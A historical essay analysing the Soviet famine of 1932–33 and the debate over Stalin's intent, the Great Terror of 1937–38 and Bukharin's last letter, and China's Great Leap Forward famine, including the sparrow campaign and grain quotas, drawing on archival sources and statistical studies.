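The fate of officials in Orekhov, a district of southern Ukraine, suggests why so few people told the Soviet leaders that the quotas were impossible. A farm chairman questioned by the secret police said the district party secretary had told him to accept his quota on paper and deliver only part of it. According to his testimony, reprinted in *Famine in Ukraine*, the secretary added that the district leaders knew nobody could meet it. Stalin sent the file to party secretaries across the country as proof that most organisers of sabotage were "Communists" in name only, and proposed five to ten years' imprisonment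 for the officials. The testimony is weak evidence because the police could easily have frightened the chairman, but the file would still have discouraged other secretaries from reporting impossible quotas.

Estimates of famine deaths across the Soviet Union range from 5 to 10.8 million. Davies and Wheatcroft put the total at 5.5 to 6.5 million. For Ukraine, Markevich and colleagues cite demographers' estimates of 2.6 and 3.9 million, and the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Famine-Genocide of 1932–3* gives about four million. In Kazakhstan, where the government forced nomadic herders to settle and took their animals, between 1 and 1.5 million people died, most of them ethnic Kazakhs. The government denied the famine, and several Western visitors repeated the denial.

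### Sholokhov's letters to Stalin

Stalin received reports of the famine. When a Ukrainian party official asked him for help, he accused the man of making up a fable about famine to frighten the leadership. Mikhail Sholokhov was harder to dismiss because he supported collectivization, had written *And Quiet Flows the Don*, and was perhaps the most admired young novelist in the country.

*From the correspondence between M.A.Sholokhov and I.V. Stalin* contains their exchange from the spring of 1933, which survives in Stalin's archive. On 4 April Sholokhov wrote that grain collectors in his home district on the Don had evicted families in winter and forbidden the neighbours to take them in, beaten people, locked them undressed in cold barns, and staged mock executions. He insisted that this was an approved method across the whole district, not the isolated excesses Stalin had blamed in 1930.

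In response to the letter, Stalin asked how much grain the district needed, released about 2,000 tons of rye for it, and sent a senior official to investigate. But on 6 May he wrote that Sholokhov had seen only one side of the matter. He said the grain growers had committed sabotage, were willing to leave the workers and the Red Army without bread, and had waged a "silent war" against Soviet power, even if without bloodshed.

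Stalin had accepted the facts but kept his theory, which treated peasants who ate their own grain or worked badly because they were hungry as enemy soldiers. His speeches that winter had prepared for this conclusion. On 11 January he told the party that the kulaks were beaten but not finished off, and that many had wormed their way into the collective farms. By that reasoning, every failure of the farms was further evidence of enemies inside them.

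Stalin still believed, or at least said, that there was grain to be found. At the time, he maintained that the 1932 harvest was larger than the previous year's. But by May 1933 he was sending rye to the people Sholokhov described, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that they were merely hiding food.

### Kopelev among the collectors

Many of the people who searched the villages for grain were young. Lev Kopelev was twenty in the winter of 1932–33, when he went to the countryside with a travelling newspaper that urged peasants to deliver their grain. He wrote that his generation had been raised as "fanatical adepts of a new creed" that held factories and tractors sacred. He was elated when the Stalingrad works reached 120 tractors a day.

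Kopelev was present when collectors took the last food from families. He heard the children screaming and saw the men's faces, and found it painful to watch and worse to take part in. He told himself he must not give in to "debilitating pity", because he was carrying out a historical necessity and getting bread for the socialist fatherland. Goichenko's *Krasnyi apokalypsys*, the testimony of another former activist, uses as an epigraph Kopelev's later admission that he had been certain of his ideological superiority to the peasants and ashamed of feeling simple compassion while he robbed them.

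He felt compassion but considered it a weakness, and he needed more ideological justification to do this work than a more callous young man would have.

He also explained how he missed the contradictions. In the spring of 1932 the government promised peasants free trade in grain, and in August it threatened them with the camps for trading without permission. When his father and other older men at his factory complained that the new internal passports copied the tsarist police, he argued with them. Stalin's claim that collective farms might serve the enemy seemed to him an example of dialectical intelligence. He noticed the contradictions only decades later, when he compared his memories with old newspapers in the Lenin Library.

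Kopelev may have misremembered after so many years, and a man confessing his guilt may shape the story, but he had no obvious reason to make his younger self look worse. In 1945 he protested against the Red Army's treatment of German civilians, and the party expelled him for, among other things, "showing pity for the German" population, according to Gulag History's *Lev Kopelev*. He then spent years in the camps.

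### Did Stalin intend the famine?

Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) made the best-known case that Stalin used the famine as a weapon against both the peasants and the Ukrainian nation. Conquest called it a terror-famine. Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine* (2017) renewed the case with documents from the opened archives. She accepts that collectivization caused hunger in many regions, but argues that the leadership's decisions in the autumn of 1932, including the blacklists and the closing of the border, turned hunger in Ukraine into mass death.

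The timing supports her argument. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that "we may lose Ukraine", after party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken against the grain quotas. On 14 December the Politburo accused Ukrainian nationalists in the party of sabotaging the grain collection, and that winter it also abandoned its policy of promoting the Ukrainian language and Ukrainian officials.

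Davies and Wheatcroft reply that nobody has found an order to starve anyone, even in the most secret papers. Historians do have the proposal Stalin signed for the Katyn massacre of 1940, when the Soviet police shot thousands of Polish prisoners. For the famine, they have at least 35 secret decisions to send food to the countryside, though all were inadequate. Molotov and Kaganovich described the hunger to Stalin as an evil, though they blamed it on peasants and bad officials. The secret police criticised local officials for removing peasants' food stocks, which would be odd if the police knew of a policy of starvation. The towns went hungry too, and urban death rates in June and July 1933 were about double the normal level.

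Ellman agrees that Stalin did not set out to starve anyone in 1929, but argues that by 1933 he was content for some peasants, the "idlers" and class enemies, to die. On 19 February, with the famine near its peak, Stalin repeated Lenin's line that he who does not work shall not eat. A month later an official reported that rural organisations were applying the slogan without qualification: "let them perish". Ellman also considers the quota cuts a poor defence of Stalin, since the government could not collect grain that did not exist. He notes that Tsar Alexander III organised relief sooner and more generously during the famine of 1891.

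The two sides in the debate over Stalin's intent are closer than their labels suggest. In 2003 Conquest wrote to Davies and Wheatcroft that he did not believe Stalin had "purposely inflicted" the famine. He thought Stalin could have prevented it once it was imminent, but put other Soviet interests first, "thus consciously abetting it". Davies and Wheatcroft call their own view close to this. The remaining dispute is whether Stalin wanted any peasants to die. Davies and Wheatcroft add that nobody can know why he made a particular decision about grain, since he may have feared for the towns or wrongly believed that peasants were hiding stores.

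### Markevich, Naumenko and Qian on Ukrainian deaths

Davies and Wheatcroft explain the high Ukrainian death toll by geography: Ukraine grew grain, so it suffered most when the harvest failed and the state came for grain. Markevich and colleagues tested this with data for 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus between 1923 and 1940. Records of deaths by ethnicity do not exist, so they asked whether mortality rose more in provinces where more Ukrainians had lived before the famine. In simplified form, their equation is:

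deaths per 1,000 = b × (Ukrainian share × famine) + c × (grain per head × famine) + other factors

The famine term is 1 during the famine and 0 otherwise, so b and c measure what changed during the famine. The other factors include urbanisation, each province's normal death rate, and anything that affected all provinces in the same year. b should be positive if Ukrainians died at higher rates, and c should be negative if poor local harvests caused the deaths.

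They estimated that, among provinces with similar weather and urbanisation, an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians. The average death rate in normal years was 21 per 1,000. They found no reliable sign that provinces with less grain per head suffered more.

The model gives 2.26 million famine deaths in the three republics. If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as their neighbours, who were mostly Russians, it gives 0.51 million, a reduction of 77 percent. In Ukraine alone the reduction is 92 percent.

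Several further comparisons make coincidence unlikely:

- The pattern also holds outside Ukraine, where a quarter of the Ukrainians in the sample lived.
- Other ethnic minorities did not die at higher rates than Russians.
- The famine of 1892 shows no such pattern.
- Death rates dropped sharply at the border between Ukraine and Russia, but the drop disappears after allowing for how many Ukrainians lived on each side.

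They also attribute roughly half of the extra Ukrainian deaths to unequal grain collection. For the same harvest, the state took a share 18 percentage points higher from an entirely Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. The travel ban and the confiscation of other foods may account for some of the rest.

The results explain who died better than why there was a famine, because the equation removes whatever affected every province in a given year, including a general shortage. The separate claim that Ukraine grew enough to feed itself holds only by a thin margin. If the 1932 harvest had been shared equally, each person there would have had 0.79 kilograms a day before any losses in storage, against the standard of 0.78. But the standard allows for heavy labour, and people can survive on less.

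The study does not settle intent either, by its own account. Planners had already set harsher targets for Ukrainian areas in 1928, but they assumed harvests large enough to meet those targets without starvation. They may have singled out Ukrainians because of their ethnicity or because they were the peasants who resisted most. Secret police reports suggest that resistance to collectivization was stronger in provinces with a larger share of Ukrainians, though the statistical evidence is modest.

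This distinction matters because the United Nations convention of 1948 defines genocide as acts intended to destroy, "in whole or in part, a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". The convention does not protect social classes, so it does not cover the elimination of the kulaks. It also does not cover a government that merely lets people die. The website Russia's Periphery reports that Ellman considers "negligent genocide" to be outside the convention's scope.

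The Ukrainian historian Stanislav Kulʹchytsʹkyi (2015) therefore separates two events. He regards the famine across the Soviet Union as an unwanted result of Stalin's economic policy, and the famine in Ukraine, the North Caucasus and the Lower Volga as deliberate killing by the secret police. *The Soviet Famine of 1932–1933 Reconsidered* (Kuromiya 2008) finds too little evidence that Stalin caused the famine in order to kill millions or that it was an ethnic genocide. The statistical study strengthens the claim that the state treated Ukrainians worse because they were Ukrainian, or because it took being Ukrainian as a sign of disloyalty, but it does not show that the state meant to destroy them. Nobody can run the same test for the Kazakhs, who lost a larger share of their people, because no reliable mortality records survive from Kazakhstan in those years.

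## The Great Terror of 1937–38 and the death of the Old Bolsheviks

In 1933 Stalin blamed the failures of the collective farms on kulaks hidden inside them. In 1937 he claimed to find hidden enemies in the factories, the army and the party itself. Between August 1937 and November 1938 the political police shot about 700,000 people. The leaders clearly intended these deaths, whereas their intent in the famine is open to question. The best-known victims were Old Bolsheviks, who had joined the party before the revolution, when membership could mean prison or exile, but most of the other victims had never belonged to the party.

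### From the Kirov murder to the show trials

On 1 December 1934 a gunman killed Sergei Kirov, the party's leader in Leningrad. That evening Avel Yenukidze, a senior official, signed a directive to speed up terrorism cases, refuse all petitions for pardon and carry out death sentences at once. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the party after Stalin's death, told a closed session of party delegates that Stalin had initiated the directive and that the Politburo approved it only two days later (*Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'*, 1956). Yenukidze, an old friend of Stalin, became a victim himself. *Lenin's Brain and Other Tales from the Secret Soviet Archives* (Gregory, 2008) prints an interrogation in which he confesses to recruiting fifteen men for a revolt inside the Kremlin.

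Historians have long argued about whether Stalin arranged Kirov's murder. Nikolaevskii's *Letter of an Old Bolshevik* (1936), an early account of a party leadership divided over Kirov, supposedly came from conversations with Nikolai Bukharin, but many historians doubt its authenticity. Stalin certainly made use of the murder. In August 1936 Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, two of Lenin's closest colleagues before the revolution, stood trial in Moscow with fourteen others. They confessed to plotting the murder with Trotsky, by then in exile, and the court sentenced all sixteen to death.

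The second trial, in January 1937, had seventeen defendants, including Georgy Pyatakov, who had helped run Soviet heavy industry. They confessed to sabotage and to working for Germany and Japan. The third ran from 2 to 13 March 1938. Its twenty-one defendants included Bukharin; Alexei Rykov, who had followed Lenin as head of the government; and Genrikh Yagoda, whose police had prepared the first trial (McKinsey 2011). Stalin had replaced Yagoda with Nikolai Yezhov in September 1936, complaining in a telegram that the police were four years behind in unmasking the conspirators.

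After the first trial, an accused communist could no longer clear himself by agreeing with the party. Stalin told Bukharin why at a Central Committee meeting in December 1936, in a speech reproduced in *Extract from J.V. Stalin's presentation (Dec. 1936 CC Plenum)*. When Zinoviev and Kamenev renounced their mistakes in 1932, he said, the party trusted them because it assumed that a communist fights openly for his ideas. "We believed them; we were mistaken." In an exchange printed in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Attacks on Bukharin and Rykov*, Stalin added that the conspirators had begged the English not to make them admit their real platform because it would outrage the people. By this reasoning, a loyal statement could be a disguise, and the lack of any treasonable programme showed only that the traitors were hiding it.

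### Order 00447

On 3 July 1937 Stalin sent a telegram ordering the regions to list returned kulaks and criminals within five days, and to divide them into those to shoot and those to send away. Gregory reports that Yezhov met Stalin fifteen times over the next four weeks. On 30 July Yezhov issued Order No. 00447 of the NKVD, the interior commissariat that ran the political police. Orton (2023), in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)*, reproduces it largely from *The Road to Terror*, a collection of party and police documents by the historians J. Arch Getty and Oleg Naumov.

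The procedure was as follows:

1. Yezhov gave each region two quotas. The first was for people to shoot, and the second was for people to imprison for eight to ten years, normally in camps.
2. Local NKVD groups drew up lists, made the arrests and investigated in a "swift and simplified manner". They also had to uncover each prisoner's accomplices, which produced more names.
3. A troika, a panel of three headed by the regional NKVD chief, passed sentence without seeing the accused. There was no defence lawyer and no appeal.
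4. NKVD officers shot the condemned and kept the time and place secret.

The quotas totalled 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison within four months. An extract in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Mass Repressions* gives Moscow region's quotas as 5,000 to shoot and 30,000 to imprison. The camps had their own quota of 10,000 existing prisoners to shoot. Regional chiefs could shoot fewer people than their quota, but needed Yezhov's permission to shoot more.

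Regional leaders asked for higher quotas immediately. On 1 August, four days before the operation was due to start, the chairman of the Omsk troika requested one and boasted of a "Stakhanovite" pace, a reference to the coal miner Soviet newspapers celebrated for beating his production target. According to NeMoskva (2025), he already had more than 3,000 people under arrest. Gregory suggests that regional leaders feared they would look slack, or even hostile, if they did not ask. The operation lasted fifteen months, and *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, from The Dmitriev Affair, puts the final number of executions at about five times the original quota.

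The first people on Yezhov's list were former kulaks who had finished their sentences. He added members of other parties, veterans of the White armies, tsarist officials, clergy, and criminals such as horse thieves. On paper he generally required evidence that they were still active against the regime, but the evidence in a case file might be a letter from a friend abroad or a calendar with the Tsar's portrait. By 1938 some files contained only a name, an address, an occupation and a one-line charge. The Leningrad troika passed 658 death sentences on 9 October 1937, which would be less than a minute per person if it sat for ten hours.

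The secrecy was new, since in 1918 the Bolsheviks had publicised executions to frighten others. The arrests of 1937 frightened people, but secret executions added little to that fear. They make more sense as a way of removing people whom the leaders expected to become dangerous.

### The national operations and the end of the campaign

Alongside Order 00447, Yezhov launched operations against Soviet citizens with connections to countries the leadership considered hostile. WordDisk's *National operations of the NKVD* cites the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who thinks the Spanish Civil War made Stalin fear uprisings behind the lines in a future war. The police arrested people for their ancestry, for having worked abroad, or for living near a border. The victims included foreign communists who had moved to the Soviet Union.

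The figures below come mainly from Werth's article *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, which was updated with counts that the Russian researchers Sergei Krivenko and Sergei Prudovsky published in 2021. "Harbin" refers to former employees of a Russian-built railway in China, whom the police accused of spying for Japan. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Operation | Arrested | Shot | Share shot |
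|---|---|---|---|
| Order 00447 | 831,892 | 443,220 | 53% |
| Polish | 143,810 | 111,071 | 77% |
| German | 56,747 | 41,898 | 74% |
| Harbin | 49,470 | 31,226 | 63% |
| Latvian | 22,353 | 16,575 | 74% |
| All national operations | 353,513 | 247,157 | 70% |

An older count puts the number shot under Order 00447 at 387,000. On either figure, someone arrested in the national operations was more likely to be shot than someone arrested under that order, such as a former kulak or a horse thief.

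The police also punished relatives. Under Order 00447 they were normally supposed to leave families alone, but two weeks later Yezhov ordered the police to arrest the wives of "traitors". They arrested almost 40,000 women and put about 20,000 children in orphanages.

In November 1938 Stalin stopped the campaign as abruptly as he had started it, and Lavrenty Beria replaced Yezhov. On 22 December Beria told his officers to treat as void any death sentence from the troikas and similar bodies that had not been carried out by 17 November (Potapova and Babii 2021, a study of the troika in Krasnoyarsk).

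Stalin blamed subordinates, as he had over collectivization in 1930. The police shot Yezhov in February 1940. Gregory counts only 937 arrests among NKVD employees, and thinks Stalin punished them more for their ties to superiors who had lost his favour than for what they had done.

### Counting the victims

The NKVD counted 681,692 executions in 1937 and 1938. (Snyder's figure of 682,691 is probably the same number with two digits swapped.) *Great Purge* (2018) also gives historians' estimates of 950,000 to 1.2 million deaths. Much of the gap comes from prisoners who died under interrogation, in overcrowded jails or in the camps, because the NKVD total covers only executions in cases handled by the political police.

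It may not even include every execution. The newer figures for Order 00447 and the national operations add up to about 690,000, without counting anyone condemned by a court. Werth estimates 800,000.

Khrushchev reported that the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected at the 1934 party congress, or 70 percent. He said they also arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the congress. Gregory adds that they executed 848 of these. Most of the delegates had joined the party by the end of the civil war, and Khrushchev thought it absurd to suppose that a majority of them were counter-revolutionaries.

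The 848 delegates were about one in 800 of the people the NKVD counted as executed, but each had been in far more danger than an ordinary citizen. The police shot roughly one Soviet citizen in 240, compared with seven in ten members of the Central Committee.

For decades, until historians could use the archives, the show trials led many people to think the whole Terror was a purge of the party. Khrushchev's speech did little to correct this view, because he spoke mostly about loyal communists. He also called the earlier struggle against Trotsky's, Zinoviev's and Bukharin's followers "indispensable", so he condemned Stalin's methods without clearing the men in the Moscow trials.

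### How the police obtained confessions

Troikas and courts accepted confessions in place of other evidence, so interrogators concentrated on getting them. In the extracts Time published as *Khrushchev's Denunciation of Stalin*, Khrushchev says a person comes to confess to crimes he has not committed "only in one way", through torture.

Khrushchev's chief example was Robert Eikhe, a party member since 1905, who signed a confession written by his interrogators because they tortured him, not out of faith in the party. Eikhe withdrew it in court in February 1940 and said that he would die believing in the truth of party policy, as he had all his life. The police shot him two days later. Khrushchev presented him simply as an eminent comrade whom Stalin had wronged, though Yezhov had named Eikhe to the troika for Western Siberia in Order 00447.

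Besides inflicting pain, interrogators promised prison instead of death, threatened relatives or offered to spare them, and appealed to prisoners' patriotism. One minor official later told investigators that she had confessed to plotting with people she had never met because she had no strength left and no longer cared whether she was shot. Leonid Zakovsky, who chaired the Leningrad troika, offered a tortured party member named Rozenblum his life in exchange for false testimony. Zakovsky said the NKVD would write it and Rozenblum would have four or five months to learn it.

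Peasants arrested in the mass operations only had to sign confessions that nobody outside the police would read, but the defendants in the Moscow trials had to repeat theirs in public, before foreign diplomats and journalists. Fear for themselves and their families can explain much of this, but interrogators could also tell a lifelong communist that the party needed his confession. Vladimir Ivanov, a defendant in the third trial, refused a lawyer and told the court that he was there to bear full responsibility for his crimes. The transcript alone doesn't show whether he was trying to serve the party or only reciting a part. Bukharin, however, left private evidence of what he was thinking.

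### Bukharin's last letter to Stalin

Bukharin joined the Bolsheviks as a student, spent six years in exile and edited *Pravda*, the party newspaper, after the revolution. He was one of the party's leading theorists and most popular figures. In 1920 he defended coercion, including shooting, as a way of making communist people out of the human material left by capitalism. He then changed his mind about the peasants and became the main defender of Lenin's New Economic Policy. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Nikolai Bukharin*, he was Stalin's chief ally in driving Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev out of the party. When Stalin turned against private farming, Bukharin opposed him and lost his posts in 1929.

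Nikolai Bukharin went on hunger strike against the charges in early 1937. Before the police arrested him that February, he made his young wife, Anna Larina, memorise a letter asking future party leaders to clear his name. The state prosecutor questioned him on 1 December 1937, according to the transcript of his last plea at Art Bin. He had admitted belonging to the leadership of a secret organisation that planned terrorism, kulak uprisings and the violent overthrow of the government. On 10 December he wrote to Stalin that none of it was true.

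In a letter to Stalin, Bukharin promised to retract nothing in public but gave his word of honour that he was innocent. He said he had been obliged to confirm the accusations because otherwise people might have thought he had not laid down his arms. The letter appears in *The Road to Terror* and in Nicolas Werth's French translation, *Boukharine à Staline* (1937).

He then tried to see the purge from the leadership's side. He wrote that a general purge was a "great and bold idea", connected with the threat of war and the move to democracy (a new constitution had promised secret elections). In his account, it took in the guilty, the doubtful and the potentially doubtful, so it could not leave him out. He wrote that it would give the leaders a complete guarantee, and that it would be petty to treat his own miserable person as equal to interests of world-historical importance.

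After years of working beside Stalin, Bukharin could not tell whether Stalin believed the charges, and this tormented him more than anything else. If Stalin knew they were false and was using them for the purge, Bukharin could accept his fate. But if Stalin believed them, Bukharin's confession was misleading the party and helping to destroy the other people it incriminated, and he was knowingly doing evil.

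The letter is hard to use as evidence of what he believed, because he was begging. He asked to die before the trial, or to take morphine instead of being shot. He offered to go to America and campaign against Trotsky, leaving his wife as a hostage for six months, or to spend 25 years in a camp, where he would set up a university and a museum. He had every reason to praise Stalin's plans, whether or not he believed in them. He had also had his wife memorise another letter, in the hope that his name would be cleared later.

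But flattery does not explain why Bukharin insisted on his innocence, which undermined the confession Stalin wanted. His argument for the purge was also familiar to any Bolshevik. In 1918 the party had shot hostages for belonging to a class, and his phrase "potentially doubtful" extended the same principle to communists. He protested that he was innocent, but not that it was wrong to kill innocent people as a precaution. Torture and fear for his family may account for his confession. His beliefs gave him a reason to think it honourable and left him few grounds for objecting to his treatment.

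Stalin went ahead with the trial. In court Bukharin accepted responsibility for everything the supposed organisation had done, whether or not he had known of it, but denied spying and denied planning to kill Lenin. The police shot him on 15 March 1938. *Barclay or Kutuzov* (2016) suggests that Stalin still had the letter in mind in 1947. In the letter, Bukharin had compared himself to Barclay de Tolly, a Russian general falsely accused of treason during Napoleon's invasion, and a passage in an article Stalin published that year seems to answer him.

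Larina spent most of the next two decades in camps and exile, and her son with Bukharin grew up without knowing who his father was. The Soviet government did not clear Bukharin's name until 1988, according to *Bukharin's Letter From the Grave* in The Moscow Times.

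## China's Great Leap Forward and its famine, 1958–1962

The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was Mao's attempt to make China an industrial power within a few years by putting hundreds of millions of peasants to work on fields, dams and furnaces. It led to the deadliest famine on record. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) report in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that Mao had warned party members in 1957 not to commit "Stalin's mistake" of taking so much grain that the peasants turned against the government.

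The party had some grounds for confidence. Harvests had risen almost every year since 1949, and public health campaigns had nearly wiped out smallpox, plague and cholera. In *Great Leap into Famine*, Ó Gráda (2011) thinks these successes persuaded the leaders that much faster growth was possible. But China was still one of the poorest countries in the world, so it had little margin for mistakes about food.

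Few people still felt safe urging caution. Premier Zhou Enlai and others had displeased Mao in 1956 by asking for a slower pace, according to *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China* (2016). In 1957 the party purged several hundred thousand people as "rightists", including some of the statisticians who would have checked harvest figures. In 1958 it merged the collective farms into communes of several thousand households. Peasants had to eat in communal kitchens and could not store their own grain or move away, so families had nothing to fall back on if the commune ran out of food.

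### Mistakes about farming, steel and sparrows

Some of the Leap's farming methods came from Trofim Lysenko, a botanist Stalin had backed and whose theories China adopted in the early 1950s. Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. The second idea appealed to communists because it made plants resemble members of a class, who have a common interest.

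Close planting followed from Lysenko's claim that seedlings do not compete, which implied that a field sown with several times the usual seed should yield several times as much. Crowded seedlings do compete for light, water and nutrients, and many die, so communes wasted seed as well as land. Deep ploughing, which Soviet agronomists also recommended, is less absurd, since loosening the soil somewhat deeper can help roots grow. But some communes dug down a metre or more, often by hand, and buried the fertile topsoil under poor subsoil.

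These methods would have done little harm as small experiments, and farmers would have seen the results within a season. But the leaders expected such large harvests that the communes sowed grain on about 9 percent less land in 1959 than in 1958.

The steel campaign took workers away from the harvest. In 1958 Mao doubled that year's steel target to 10.7 million tons, and tens of millions of people built small furnaces in villages and courtyards. The furnaces could not reach the temperatures or the purity that steel requires, and much of their output was brittle iron that factories could not use. ChinaFile reports that, to meet their targets, local officials ordered farmers to melt down their tools. Meanwhile, crops rotted in the fields because there were not enough people to harvest them.

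Mao put sparrows on a list of four pests, with rats, flies and mosquitoes, because farmers had told him in 1955 that sparrows ate grain. The biologist Zhu Xi warned him that sparrows also eat the insects that destroy crops, and that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eradicate them in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead. From 1958 millions of people smashed nests and banged pots to keep the birds flying until they dropped from exhaustion. When sparrows took refuge in the Polish embassy in Beijing, a crowd drummed outside for two days, and the staff needed shovels to clear away the dead birds. The campaign killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

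Nobody had counted sparrows beforehand, so Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated where they had lived. They used modern sightings to work out which climates and soils suit sparrows, and gave each county a suitability score. They then compared harvests in 610 rural counties from 1954 to 1965, using figures from local histories that county committees compiled in the 1990s. In simplified form:

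harvest = b × (sparrow suitability × campaign years) + county effect + year effect

As in the study of Ukrainian deaths, the last two terms remove lasting local differences and nationwide shocks, so b measures how much more the harvest fell in places that had more sparrows before the campaign. In counties one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows, the rice harvest fell by a further 5.3 percent and the wheat harvest by a further 8.7 percent. Before the campaign, harvests had not been falling in those counties relative to others. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and suffer less from locusts, did better there.

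Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the crop losses of the famine years to the killing of sparrows. Their national estimate assumes that losses rose in proportion to how suitable an area was for sparrows. Nobody recorded insect numbers systematically at the time, so the explanation that killing sparrows let more insects survive to eat the crops is an inference, though a reasonable one.

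### From claimed harvests to grain quotas

In June 1958 a commune at Chayashan in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of nearly 16 tons a hectare, when the national average was under one ton. Newspapers celebrated, and other communes soon claimed far more. To support such claims, some cadres moved ripening plants from many fields into one before inspectors arrived. Mao visited Suiping, the county that included Chayashan. A year later he recalled the commune's party secretary telling him that it had received 3,000 visitors a day in the summer of 1958 (*Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*).

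Exaggerated harvest reports moved up the party's hierarchy. A commune that reported less than its neighbours looked lazy or politically suspect, so communes had a reason to match the highest claim, and counties, prefectures and provinces had the same reason to pass it on. Late in 1958 the government announced a harvest of 375 million tons, but the standard estimate is now about 200 million. The central leadership gave each province a quota, which the province divided among its prefectures, and so on down to the villages.

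An example with invented numbers shows what this did to the people at the bottom. A commune has 10,000 members, and the state takes 30 percent of the harvest it believes the commune produced, roughly the average share it took from the counties in the sparrow study during these years. The example uses Meng and colleagues' conversion of 3,587 calories per kilogram of grain.

| | Honest report | Harvest claimed at double | Same claim, poor harvest |
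|---|---|---|---|
| True harvest (tons) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Claimed harvest | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| State quota | 900 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Kept for seed | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Left to eat | 1,800 | 900 | 300 |
| Kilograms per person per day | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Calories per person per day | 1,770 | 880 | 290 |

Meng and colleagues estimate that people needed an average of 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy children, and 804 to stay alive. The commune would have slightly less than the first amount if it reported its harvest honestly, but its false claim leaves it barely enough to survive. After one poor harvest, the quota of 30 percent on paper takes 75 percent of the real crop, and people starve. Eating the seed as well would raise the ration only to about 590 calories and would reduce the next harvest.

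The central government had some reason to distrust officials who reported shortages, because before the Leap village leaders had often understated their harvests to keep grain. In 1958 and 1959 cadres searched and beat peasants to find grain that often did not exist. Some village leaders handed over the full quota because they trusted the new government to send grain back if they ran out, as it had done in earlier years.

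In *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book on the famine, Dikötter calls the idea that the state took too much grain by mistake "largely a myth", at most partly true of the autumn of 1958. He has a point about 1959, because by August the government had lowered its figure for the 1958 harvest to 250 million tons, yet it took a larger share of the next harvest.

### Why food-rich regions starved

Meng and colleagues calculate from national figures that even after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, rural China still had an average of about 2,330 calories per person per day, almost three times what people needed to survive. If that is right, the famine happened because the remaining grain was distributed too unevenly across the countryside.

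"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" tests whether more people died where farmers grew less, using data from 19 provinces. Because the harvest reports of the Leap years were suspect, it estimates production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. It found no link between grain per head and deaths in normal years, but during the famine, provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates. Similarly, in 511 counties, the 1990 census counted fewer survivors born in the famine years where growing conditions were better.

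"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" attributes famine in productive regions to grain quotas that the state fixed in advance, from harvests two or more years old, and could not adjust quickly. Suppose region A normally grows 250 tons of grain and region B 170, and each needs 100 to feed its people. Allowing for an occasional bad year, the government plans to take 106 tons from A and 29 from B to feed a city. Then the harvest falls by a fifth everywhere. A grows 200 tons and keeps 94, which is too little, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. A runs short because its harvest fell by more tons than B's and its quota was not reduced.

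They estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. The range is rough because they had to reconstruct how much grain the planners expected each province to grow. They also cite a study in which James Kung and Shuo Chen attribute about 16 percent of the deaths to politically radical provincial leaders who collected more grain.

Ó Gráda is less sure that there was enough food. If the figure of 200 million tons is inflated, or includes the husks, the margin was much thinner. He also finds that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions and where the harvest fell most. The link with falling harvests fits the theory of fixed quotas. The link with poverty is harder to reconcile with it, although a province may grow plenty of grain per head and still be poor in everything else.

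Counties that had lost more sparrows faced higher quotas just as their harvests fell. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that the government genuinely expected the campaign against sparrows to raise output. In 1960 Vice-Premier Tan Zhenlin was still claiming that crop yields were growing steadily because the sparrows had gone.

By one estimate, the killing of sparrows led to nearly two million deaths, or 6.5 percent of the toll. The effect is clearest in 1960, when counties one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, against an average death rate of 33.9. For 1958 to 1961 together, the same measure shows no reliable effect, though a simpler comparison between the more suitable half of counties and the less suitable half does. The estimate of harvest losses is firmer than the estimate of deaths.

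### Lushan, July–August 1959

The party's leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan in July 1959, after a spring of food shortages. Mao had already been restraining the campaign for some months. In April he had written to officials down to the village production team, telling them to report honestly and not to plant too densely. Time's *No Dissent*, a recollection of the meeting, describes an upbeat start and a hope that the leaders would correct the radical policies.

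Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, came from a poor peasant family and had commanded the Chinese army in Korea. He had visited his home province of Hunan and doubted the harvest figures he heard. On 14 July he wrote Mao a private letter. He began with the Leap's achievements and blamed nobody by name. Then he wrote that the steel campaign had brought losses as well as gains, that exaggeration had spread throughout the country, and that "petit-bourgeois fanaticism" had led the party into errors. He thought putting politics in command was no substitute for economic laws.

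Mao had Peng's letter printed and handed to everyone at the meeting. On 23 July he answered it in a long speech. He accepted the main responsibility for the steel campaign and admitted that it had caused great chaos. He conceded "a bit of petit-bourgeois fanaticism, but not all that much", and said the party had lost touch with the masses for only two or three months. He also said that if the government deserved to fall, he would go to the countryside and lead the peasants against it, and that if the army would not follow him, he would raise another. After that, the generals and party secretaries in the room had to choose between Mao and Peng, whatever they thought of the steel campaign.

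In August the Central Committee sided with Mao and condemned Peng and three others, including the army's chief of staff and the party secretary of Hunan, as an anti-party group. Peng confessed. In a September letter, printed in Mao's *Selected Works*, he thanked Mao for his patience and said that his own bourgeois outlook was deep-rooted. That month Mao mocked critics who complained whenever pork, soap or women's hair-grips ran short. Peng lost his post, and Red Guards persecuted him during the Cultural Revolution until he died.

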